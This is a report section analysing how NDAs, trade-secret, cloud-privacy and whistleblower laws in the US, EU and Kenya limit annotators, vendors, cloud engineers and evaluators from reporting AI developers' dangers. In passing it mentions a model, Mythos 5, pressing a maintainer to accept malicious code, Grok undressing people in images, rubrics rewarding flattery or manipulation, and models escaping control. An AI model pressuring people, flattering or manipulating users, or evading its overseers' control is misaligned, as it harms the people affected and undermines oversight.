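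## Which contracts and secrecy laws stop observers from reporting?

A customer that complains about a developer may lose its supplier. For annotators, vendors' staff, cloud engineers and evaluators, saying anything at all may also break a contract or a secrecy law. Several of these contracts and laws have exceptions for people who report crimes, but the exceptions rarely cover dangers that break no law, and many of the warning signs in the previous sections involved such dangers.

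### What data workers sign

Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a study of content moderators and data labellers by a labour-rights group, draws on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 75 of the 105 workers Equidem approached in Colombia declined to be interviewed, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Organisers and union leaders in these countries blamed NDAs. Some workers may have declined because they were busy or wary of strangers, so NDAs probably don't explain every refusal.

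The workers who did talk often thought their NDAs covered almost everything. Onyango, a young Kenyan labeller on subcontracted work for Meta and OpenAI, said, "I cannot share anything with my family." A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025) had nightmares about the material but feared discussing them in therapy would break the agreement. Another data worker told AFP (2025) about her working life but could not name a former employer because of an NDA. An overseer who received a complaint without the employer's name would not know which company to ask.

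Workers often can't check what they agreed to because nobody gave them copies of the documents. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five former workers of Sama and Teleperformance, another outsourcing company, seek these documents under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This EU law lets people demand the personal data an organisation holds about them. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, but they have offices in Europe and eventually handed over part of what the workers wanted. The exchange lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Two of the five workers, both from Sama, received their NDAs.

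According to Tighanimine and colleagues, clause 1 of the Sama agreement defines confidential information to include information about employees, personal data and any information related to the company's operations. The last category is the widest and would cover an annotator's instructions, the client's name, the kind of footage on the screen, the time allowed for each task and the length of a shift. If the annotators who worked on footage from Meta's smart glasses signed the same text, one who told a friend that the clips showed people undressing would have broken it, even without identifying anybody.

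Under clause 6, these duties last for five years after the worker leaves. Clause 7 lets Sama seek money and an injunction, a court order to stop talking. One worker's first copy was missing the page with clauses 4 to 11, which include both of these terms, and the worker got that page only after asking again. A contract with 17 clauses may also contain an exception for reports to the authorities, but a worker without a copy can't check.

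A broad secrecy clause isn't necessarily enforceable. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a 2025 guide from a US campaign group, explains that an NDA can't stop someone from reporting unlawful activity to the government. It also cites McLaren Macomb, in which the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a Michigan hospital had broken labour law by offering departing staff agreements with broad secrecy terms. But that ruling rests on employees' right to discuss their working conditions, and the labour law behind it excludes independent contractors, which is how many platforms classify their annotators. The guide warns that such cases don't let people ignore their NDAs, and advises them to see a lawyer first.

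*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking an NDA. Wylie had worked at Cambridge Analytica, a firm that harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising, and federal inquiries followed his disclosures. He was never a Facebook employee, so his case is a rare example of an outsider's report greatly affecting a technology company.

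### What a developer must prove about a trade secret

To enforce an NDA, a company mainly has to show that the person signed it and disclosed something it covers. A company can also use trade-secret law against people who signed nothing, but it has to prove more. Under US federal law, it must show that the information is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. It must also show that the defendant obtained the secret improperly, or used or disclosed it without consent despite having reason to know of a duty to keep it secret. Having everyone sign an NDA helps prove that the company took reasonable steps, which gives its lawyers a reason to write the NDA broadly.

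The weights in a rubric probably qualify as a trade secret, since a competitor could copy them. xAI would have a harder time arguing that its competitors could profit from knowing that Grok undressed people in images on request. A developer that wanted to suppress a fact like that would have a better chance with the NDA.

Theft of trade secrets is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, prosecutors must prove that the person meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Someone who warns an official for no reward probably doesn't intend any economic benefit. A separate offence, punishable by up to 15 years, covers people who take a secret intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, whether or not they have an economic motive.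 An American engineer who wants to send a developer's training methods to a European regulator should therefore ask a lawyer about this offence too.

### Two exceptions for people who report violations

In 2016 Congress gave individuals immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law for certain disclosures. They can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". They don't have to prove that anyone broke the law. They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal, which keeps it from the public.

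Employers must mention this immunity in any contract about confidential information with an employee, contractor or consultant. The penalty for leaving it out is small. The employer can still sue that person, but it cannot recover its legal fees or extra damages.

The immunity has several gaps. It protects individuals, so an evaluator's employee could use it, but the organisation that signed the developer's contract might not be able to. Its wording blocks trade-secret claims but not claims for breach of contract, though a US court may refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime. It also doesn't excuse getting into files without permission, so an annotator who describes what appeared on the screen is much safer legally than one who breaks into a manager's folder for proof.

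The other exception is Rule 21F-17 under US securities law, which bars anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual" from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible securities law violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Such actions include enforcing an NDA or threatening to enforce one. The rule's main exception is for information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality.

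The rule applies to more than employers. National Law Review describes a case in which the SEC settled charges against three financial firms for impeding clients from reporting. A company can also break the rule without stopping anyone. In a 2021 case summarised by the law firm Proskauer, the SEC objected to wording in a company's compliance manual, although it knew of no one the wording had stopped from reporting. An annotator or a cloud engineer could therefore complain about a clause before anyone enforces it.

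But the rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities. If a developer told investors it had fixed a dangerous fault and a contractor knew it hadn't, the contractor could report possible fraud. If the developer honestly told investors about the fault and carried on, the contractor would probably have nothing to report under this rule.

| Disclosure | Does the trade-secret immunity apply? | Does the securities rule apply? |
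|---|---|---|
| A contractor confidentially tells a US prosecutor that a developer is hiding images of child abuse | Yes | No |
| An engineer confidentially tells the SEC that a developer lied to investors about a safety test | Yes | Yes |
| A vendor's manager tells a US official that a rubric rewards flattery, which is legal | No | No |
| An annotator in Nairobi tells Kenya's data protection commissioner about private footage | No, because the official isn't American | No |
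| An evaluator tells a journalist about a suspected crime | No | No |

The flattery example matters most for AI safety. No general law forbids training a model to flatter people, or rewarding it for guessing passwords in a simulation. If a law required developers to keep their published safety promises, some dangers would become suspected violations, and the immunity would cover reports about them. But it still wouldn't cover reports about a danger that nobody had thought to make a promise about.

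### What a cloud company may not hand over

A cloud company can face legal trouble for volunteering a customer's files even if it never signed an NDA. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* forbids companies that sell storage or computing to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of communications they hold for customers. Congress wrote the original law in 1986, long before anyone rented thousands of chips to train a model, and a court might decide that some parts of a training run, such as the model's weights, aren't communications. A cautious cloud company would probably still treat everything the customer uploaded as protected.

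The exceptions in the U.S. Code (2010) again work best for crimes and emergencies. A provider can give contents to the police if it came across them by accident and they seem to concern a crime. It can also give them to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. An engineer who saw a model attacking a hospital's computers could probably rely on the emergency exception, but it would not cover one who suspected that a model in training might become dangerous next year.

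The ban on divulging contents doesn't cover records about the customer, such as its name, its bills, how many chips it rented and when it used them. Compute accounting needs these records. However, a separate provision forbids the company from volunteering them to a US government body unless the customer consents, there is an emergency or another exception applies. That provision covers only disclosures to governments, so a cloud company has more freedom under the statute to give a developer's bills to a newspaper than to a safety regulator, although its contract with the developer would normally forbid giving them to a newspaper.

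Readings from the machines are harder to classify. Utilisation figures for one customer's chips seem to be a record about that customer. The power draw of a building with 50 tenants is weak evidence about any one of them, but if a single developer rents the whole building, the power draw reflects that developer's work.

Under the EU's GDPR, a cloud company is usually a "processor", which may handle personal data for its customer only on the customer's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If a developer's training data includes Europeans' messages, the cloud company can't send a sample to a regulator on its own initiative. The number of chips a company rented isn't normally personal data, so the GDPR is a much smaller obstacle to disclosing it.

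Governments can remove most of these obstacles by requiring disclosure of the records through a court order or a reporting law. Customers can remove some by consenting in advance. For example, a developer's cloud contract could let the provider give a named regulator the developer's chip counts and running times, but no access to its code or data.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

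The best-known dispute over secrecy in AI involved Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. This goes further than an NDA because it also covers criticism based on public facts. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites press estimates that the shares were worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

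The agreement also prohibited people from revealing that it existed, which helps explain why outsiders had heard so little about it. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described its terms in Vox. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares. He said he hadn't known about the provision for taking them back, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it.

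Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" on 4 June. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower laws, which cover reports of illegal acts, didn't help with risks that weren't yet regulated. They asked developers to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against criticism about risk, set up anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who made risk-related confidential information public after other channels had failed. Four of the signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously.

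In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's NDAs illegally discouraged reports to regulators. AIWI found no public record of the SEC acting on the complaint.

OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit terms and promised to release former employees from it, except where the clause was mutual. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the clause, but only five have publicly confirmed their release. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, under which employees may report to government agencies. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements and promised not to enforce old ones against people with safety concerns.

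Other developers have promised less. In ratings that AIWI reported in January 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that NDAs can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google got 7, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got 0 because they had published no such assurance. A company that got 0 wouldn't necessarily sue a whistleblower, but its staff can't be sure that it won't.

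These promises do little for the rest of the supply chain. Kokotajlo could negotiate because he had shares to lose, a public reputation and, later, a Harvard law professor working for free. An annotator's NDA is usually with the vendor, so OpenAI's promises to its own employees don't change it. Kokotajlo himself was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined.

### Pressure that needs no lawsuit

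Vendors rarely need to sue annotators, because they can stop offering them work. Sama workers who took part in Tighanimine and colleagues' research said that raising concerns could end a contract. One had a contract renewed for one week and then for three months. Freelancers on platforms have even less security. According to the same study, Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria, leaving workers without notice or pay. This showed workers how quickly a platform can cut them off, though it wasn't a punishment for speaking.

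Losing one job can also make it harder to find the next. Tighanimine and colleagues describe reprisals against Daniel Motaung, a moderator who demanded better conditions at Sama. They say that Sama, Meta and another contractor, Majorel, acted together against workers who joined his protests. When a few vendors serve the same clients, workers can fear a blacklist even without proof that one exists. Some foreign workers in richer countries have visas tied to their employer, so if they lose their job, they could also lose the right to stay.

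Companies can also use contracts to keep disputes small and private. Silva notes in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that one platform used by Google required workers to give up collective legal action, so each would have to pay for a separate case. An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, so other workers and regulators may never hear of it. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) support federal proposals to ban such clauses for AI whistleblowers.

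Monitoring makes it harder to report anonymously. On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* accuses the company of invasive tracking and of forcing workers through biometric identity checks before they can earn money. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers follow each worker and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research group that helped with the complaints, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole session.

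Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that no regulator had found any wrongdoing by 3 November. The identity checks also have a legitimate purpose, which is to make sure that a client paying for a German lawyer's judgement gets it from a German lawyer. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people selling verified Outlier accounts in a WhatsApp group.

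Whatever its purpose, a recording of this kind could expose a source. Suppose 400 annotators can open a set of instructions, and a newspaper prints a sentence that appeared in them for only three hours. Someone checking the logs might find that 15 people had the page open during those hours and that one of them copied the sentence. A worker who knows about the tracking has good reason to stay silent, even if nobody looks at the recording.

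### What secrecy protects

Some of this secrecy is worth keeping. Anyone who gets a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a reliable method of defeating those safeguards is dangerous if it reaches people who would misuse it. Annotators read private conversations and watch footage of people in their bedrooms, and those people need protection from gossip as much as from hackers. Vendors also have to keep each client's plans secret from other clients. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, Google quickly cut ties with the company, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's strategy. Silva cites reports that Google had provided about $150 million of Scale AI's revenue.

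Confidentiality can also help evaluators see more, as METR argued in defence of its agreement with OpenAI. But none of these reasons requires a ban on telling a regulator that something seems dangerous. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee want to limit NDAs to proprietary data and leave workers free to discuss their working conditions. A contract could similarly keep sensitive material confidential while allowing people to report safety concerns about it.

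| What needs protection | A narrower clause | What the observer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and training methods | No copying, and no disclosure to competitors or the public | Describe the problem to a regulator in confidence |
| Users' privacy | No names, images or identifying details | Say what kind of private material reaches annotators |
| Ways to defeat safeguards | No publication of working instructions | Send them securely to the developer and a government testing body |
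| An evaluator's confidential access | Time for repairs, and redaction of specified secrets | Publish its conclusions and state where the developer removed something |

An exception for reports to regulators would have to explicitly cover dangers that are legal. It could read: "Nothing in this agreement prevents you from telling a public authority, in confidence, about anything you reasonably believe could cause serious harm, whether or not it is illegal." Some people would misuse such a clause or misunderstand what they had seen, but a mistaken report made to an official in confidence does much less damage than a mistaken leak. The worker should also get a copy of the agreement in a language they read well, and a plain statement that they may talk to a lawyer, a doctor or a therapist.

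Developers and cloud companies could spread such a clause quickly, because vendors depend on their business. Silva notes that Amazon already checks whether the staff of data-labelling vendors in its cloud marketplace sign NDAs. Amazon could check for the exception at the same time. The developer would also have to promise not to drop a vendor because one of its workers used the clause. Without that promise, the end of Sama's contract with Meta would still give annotators reason to fear that using the clause could lose their employer a client.

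## Which whistleblower laws cover people outside the developer?

A contract can permit a worker to report to a regulator and still leave the company free to dismiss them for it. Anti-retaliation laws let workers claim compensation, or their old job, if an employer punishes them for a protected disclosure. Lawmakers mostly had in mind employees who report their own employer, but in the AI supply chain the person who notices a danger often works for a different company from the one responsible for it.

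If an employee of a data vendor reports a developer, the vendor might fire the employee, or the developer might drop the vendor. A law can prevent the firing only if it covers reports about wrongdoing by a company other than the employer. Few laws do this and also bind companies that never employed the whistleblower, which is necessary to stop the developer from retaliating.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they can report | To whom |
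|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of a frontier developer who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues who can investigate |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
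| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and individual contractors | An employer's practice that breaks the law or seriously endangers the public | A supervisor or a public body |
| US law on federal contractors (41 U.S.C. 4712) | Staff of companies with federal contracts or grants | Waste, abuse or lawbreaking connected with the contract, or a danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, other federal officials, courts, or the contractor's managers |
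| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including suppliers' staff | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Their organisation, the authorities, and sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, or a poor response to a serious danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers |

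### California

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its whistleblower protection extends only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, if someone is killed or injured as a result.

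This definition leaves out everyone who works for a vendor, a cloud company or an evaluator, as well as most of the developer's own staff. The xAI annotators who noticed the company's new rule on sexual content worked directly for the developer, but managing critical safety incidents wasn't their job.

The law also sets a high threshold for the risks covered employees can report. They can report a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Covered employees can also report breaches of SB 53's other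 rules, such as the duty of large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

An early draft of the law also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI. LawAI called that scope "close to ideal", but the final law dropped all three groups. LawAI did, however, have concerns about the draft's definition of a reportable risk. It gave the hypothetical example of a developer that publishes false statements about its test results when its model gives terrorists excellent guidance on conventional explosives. Someone who reported this would probably have had no protection under the draft. The final law lowered the threshold from 100 victims to 50, but its definition still doesn't list conventional explosives.

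An older statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, does more for people outside the developer. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of a law or regulation, and its text doesn't require the lawbreaker to be their employer. A vendor's employee in California could therefore tell the attorney general that a developer had ignored SB 53's rules, and the vendor couldn't legally fire them for it. But the section doesn't bind the developer, which could still switch to another vendor.

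Section 1102.5 may also protect freelancers, because California presumes that a worker is an employee. To treat a worker as an independent contractor, a company generally has to prove that it doesn't control how they work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade. A data vendor would find the second point hard to prove about its annotators, since selling annotation is its business. But a freelancer might have to win that argument in court before a judge considered the retaliation claim.

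Section 1102.5 doesn't protect people who report a danger when no law has been broken. LawAI gives the example of a company releasing a model even though it gives effective help with bioweapons after a little manipulation. SB 53 would probably now protect an employee who had tested the model for safety and reported this. Neither statute would protect an outside evaluator who reported the same problem, unless the release also broke a law or regulation.

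### New York, Illinois and other states

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it has no anti-retaliation section, so someone who reports a breach has to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

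Section 740 is broader than California's rules in two ways. It covers individual independent contractors who have no employees of their own, and it protects reports about a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if the conduct causing it is legal. Before reporting to a public body, the worker normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, unless an exception applies, such as imminent danger or a risk that someone will destroy evidence.

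But the danger or violation has to come from an "activity, policy or practice of the employer". This suits a freelancer whom a developer hires directly. It is a poor fit for a vendor's employee in New York who reports the developer the vendor works for, unless the vendor is also doing something dangerous or illegal. That employee would be better protected in California if the developer had broken a law, and might have no protection in either state if it hadn't.

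According to LawAI, Illinois's general whistleblower statute protects employees with a "good faith belief" that an activity of their employer poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. That standard is much easier to meet than SB 53's, and the statute covers employees in every industry, but it too is limited to the employer's own activities.

Elsewhere, protection may depend on judge-made law. Courts in many states bar employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. LawAI points out that even with a lawyer's help, workers have difficulty predicting whether a court will apply this rule to them.

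State AI laws can give people more violations to report without giving them more protection. By July 2026, Colorado and Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting or actively considering laws on AI disclosure, safety or discrimination, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). This analysis of the federal bill of the same name, by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, comes from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank.

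### Federal laws on contractors

US law already protects some contractors' staff in other fields. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the act also covers employees of the company's contractors. The case involved two people who worked for private firms and had reported problems with the mutual funds those firms managed. The funds had no employees of their own, so a law covering only a public company's employees would have protected nobody who worked on them.

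That ruling could help a vendor's employee who learns that Google or Meta has lied to investors about safety, but it wouldn't help with a danger the company had honestly disclosed.

Courts and officials had often read the law narrowly before then. Gitau and colleagues recount that Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the whistleblower provision, complained that such readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of these cases involved workers employed by private subsidiaries. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

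Another federal law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of companies with federal contracts or grants who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell computing to the government, so this law might protect one of their engineers who reported a dangerous AI model. A court could still require some connection between the danger and the government contract, and the text is unclear on this point.

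In 2026 both chambers of Congress passed bills to strengthen this law and its equivalent for defence contractors. The Senate's version, S. 4631, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full, would make four main changes:

- It protects contractors themselves, as well as their staff.
- It protects people who refuse an order to break a law related to their contract.
- It bars federal officials from asking a contractor to retaliate. The existing law leaves an exception for some binding orders from officials.
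- It removes an exemption for intelligence agencies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* makes the first three changes but not the last. This matters for AI because companies such as Palantir and Amazon have offered models to intelligence agencies. The House and Senate had to reconcile their bills before either could go to the president, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*.

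Neither version had become law by 1 December 2026. The Senate passed its bill without objection on 21 May, and the House passed its own on 20 July, unanimously according to NWC's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026). On 30 November the House took up the Senate's bill. Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) reports that the bill had amendments, so the Senate would have to approve them.

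Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that members approved the bill by voice vote. Glenn Grothman, the Republican who had brought it to the floor, then objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the vote. Grothman supported the bill, so he probably wanted a recorded vote rather than to block it.

### The EU Directive and the AI Act

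The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is the closest fit for a supply chain. It covers anyone who learns of a breach in a "work-related context", including employees, self-employed people, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The breach can be in their own organisation or in another they have contact with through work. An engineer at a European cloud company could therefore report a developer that rents the company's chips.

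Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. Before that date, someone might have been protected for reporting the same facts as a breach of data protection or product safety law, but not as a breach of the AI Act.

The Directive doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal, but fewer AI dangers are legal in the EU. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If such a company knew that a rubric was teaching its model to manipulate people and did nothing, it might be breaking that duty. The Directive also treats conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it complies with their wording. Whistleblowers who turn out to be wrong keep their protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true.

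People can report to their organisation or go directly to the authorities. Companies don't have to open their internal reporting channels to suppliers' staff, so an annotator at a vendor may need to report to the authorities. The Directive protects people who go public in narrower circumstances. They must usually have reported to the authorities first and waited at least three months without appropriate action. They can skip this step if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public, that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation.

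The Directive is less useful to people outside the EU. Its text doesn't require a reporter to be an EU citizen or live in the EU, and the AI Act applies to American developers that sell in Europe. An annotator in Nairobi could argue that both laws cover a report about a US model on sale in France. But each EU country enforces the Directive through its own law and courts, and a French judge can't easily make a Kenyan company rehire someone in Kenya. Sama's European offices helped former workers obtain documents under the GDPR and might also help them bring a claim under the Directive, but that use would be new and uncertain.

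Even in Europe, the requirement of contact through work could exclude someone like Katya, who never learned her client's name. She would have to identify the company before her lawyer could argue that handling its instructions every day counts as contact.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would create a national rule covering current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for their work, which would include a platform that pays freelance raters by the task.

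The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a violation of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A separate category covers security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art model. The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that one of these has occurred.

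The bill doesn't require the violation to be the employer's own. If an evaluator's employee told a regulator that a developer was ignoring a serious danger, the evaluator couldn't lawfully fire them for it. That protection could matter because an evaluator might want to distance itself from an employee who had angered a developer.

The bill protects reports to a supervisor, or to someone else at the worker's own employer who can deal with the problem. But a message from a vendor's annotator to the developer's safety team wouldn't fit any of the bill's categories of protected reports, even though that team might be able to fix the problem fastest.

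Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the phrase about failing to respond appropriately. Without it, the bill would use nearly the same standard as the law for federal employees, which courts have interpreted for three decades. They argue that the phrase would require a whistleblower to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The bill's reasonable belief standard weakens this objection, because a worker wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. But the phrase is particularly hard on outsiders, such as an annotator who sees a dangerous instruction but usually can't find out what the developer has done about it.

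They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As it stands, the bill would give federal protection to someone who reported a breach of SB 53 only if they reasonably believed the breach also involved a security lapse, a violation of federal law or a neglected danger.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If there were no final decision after 180 days, they could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. They would have to show that their report contributed to the employer's action. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A worker who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

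Twice a freelancer's lost pay may be a small sum. A rater who earned $20 an hour for 20 hours a week and lost six months of work would get $20,800 before interest and other damages. A platform might rather pay that than risk losing a developer's business. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. If the second half were the same, its maximum fine per violation would be about $12 million.

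Other suggestions for the bill include prison sentences for managers who retaliate, temporary orders that keep people in their jobs during a case, and protection for unvested shares and visas. Protecting shares would mostly benefit the developer's own staff, but protecting visas could also help foreign engineers at cloud and chip companies.

The bill had not passed when Gitau and colleagues published their analysis on 15 July 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it.

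### Access under a written agreement

AIWI and CARMA's most important supply-chain proposal concerns outside evaluators. An evaluator's employee may discover that a developer has reported its test results selectively or misled a regulator. The bill protects that person from retaliation by their own employer, but the developer doesn't employ or pay them, so it could bar them from future projects without violating the bill.

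Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone whom an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety-relevant information. They would also widen the definition of employer to include any organisation that can use a contract to influence the person's work for the developer. People for whom a complaint to the Secretary of Labor is unsuitable could go straight to court.

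This would clearly add the staff of METR, Apollo Research and the red-team vendors. It would probably add the vetted organisations that use Mythos 5.1, because the model isn't on general sale. It might also add annotators who rate an unreleased model, or who have signed an NDA to see a developer's rubrics. Those rubrics could count as safety-relevant information, although a vendor might argue that the developer gave access to the vendor, not to each annotator.

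Under the proposal, outsiders who sign a developer's confidentiality agreement would gain whistleblower protection. A developer could hardly avoid the rule by dropping the agreements, because it wants outsiders to sign them before they see an unreleased model.

Several observers would still have no protection against retaliation by the developer. A cloud engineer can access the machines but not necessarily the model, and chip counts may not be safety-relevant information. A company using the public version of a model has a written contract but no access to a non-public system. People with no agreement, such as the Philadelphia police and the maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code, would also fall outside the definition. Leaving them out matters less, because a developer has little power to punish someone who doesn't depend on it.

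### Five people in the supply chain

Suppose a freelance rater, a cloud engineer and an evaluator's employee, all living in California, each confidentially tell a suitable public authority about a US developer. A safety officer at a German bank that uses the developer's model does the same. SB 53's own protection covers none of them.

| Person | Today, if the developer broke a law | Today, if the danger is legal | Under the federal AI bill | With the AIWI and CARMA amendment |
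|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi annotator at an outsourcing firm | Perhaps under EU law, with little chance of a remedy in Kenya | Probably not | Probably not, because the bill doesn't mention work abroad | Probably not |
| US freelance rater | Yes, if California law treats them as an employee | Probably not | Yes, against the platform | Perhaps against the developer too |
| Cloud engineer | Yes, against the cloud company | Perhaps, if the company has federal contracts | Yes, against the cloud company | Little change |
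| Evaluator's employee | Yes, against the evaluator | Only if the evaluator has a federal contract or grant, and perhaps not then | Yes, against the evaluator | Yes, against the developer too |
| Customer's safety officer | Yes, if it was a breach of the AI Act or another EU law on the Directive's list | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not, because the model is on public sale |

The Nairobi annotator has the weakest legal protection, although annotators in Kenya have already supplied some of the clearest warnings. US courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. Kenya's Employment Act makes it unfair to dismiss someone for bringing a complaint against their employer, but that is little help to an annotator whose complaint is about the employer's client.

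The freelance rater would gain the most from the federal bill, because they would no longer have to prove they were an employee. The cloud engineer and the evaluator's employee already have reasonable protection against retaliation by their own employers when a law has been broken. The bill would help them mainly when the danger they report breaks no law.

The German safety officer has the best protection today for reporting another company's breach of an AI law. The bank couldn't punish the officer for the report, and the Directive bans retaliation by anyone in a work-related context, which could include the developer. But if the officer reported something the AI Act permits, they wouldn't be protected in California either.

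### When a company wants to report

A vendor or evaluator that reports a developer in its own name has much less protection than its employees would. Whistleblower laws are mostly meant to protect a person's livelihood, and their usual remedies are reinstatement and back pay. A company that reports its customer risks losing a contract, which the customer can normally end or decline to renew for almost any reason. A downstream company can complain about a model provider under Article 89 of the AI Act, but nothing in that article stops the provider from ending their contract.

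The federal AI bill protects only individuals. Under the EU Directive, too, only an individual can be a reporting person, but the Directive also protects organisations that the person owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work. The reprisals it forbids include loss of business and early cancellation of a contract for goods or services. The owner of a small European vendor might therefore do better to report a developer personally than in the company's name, because the Directive would then protect both the owner and the vendor.

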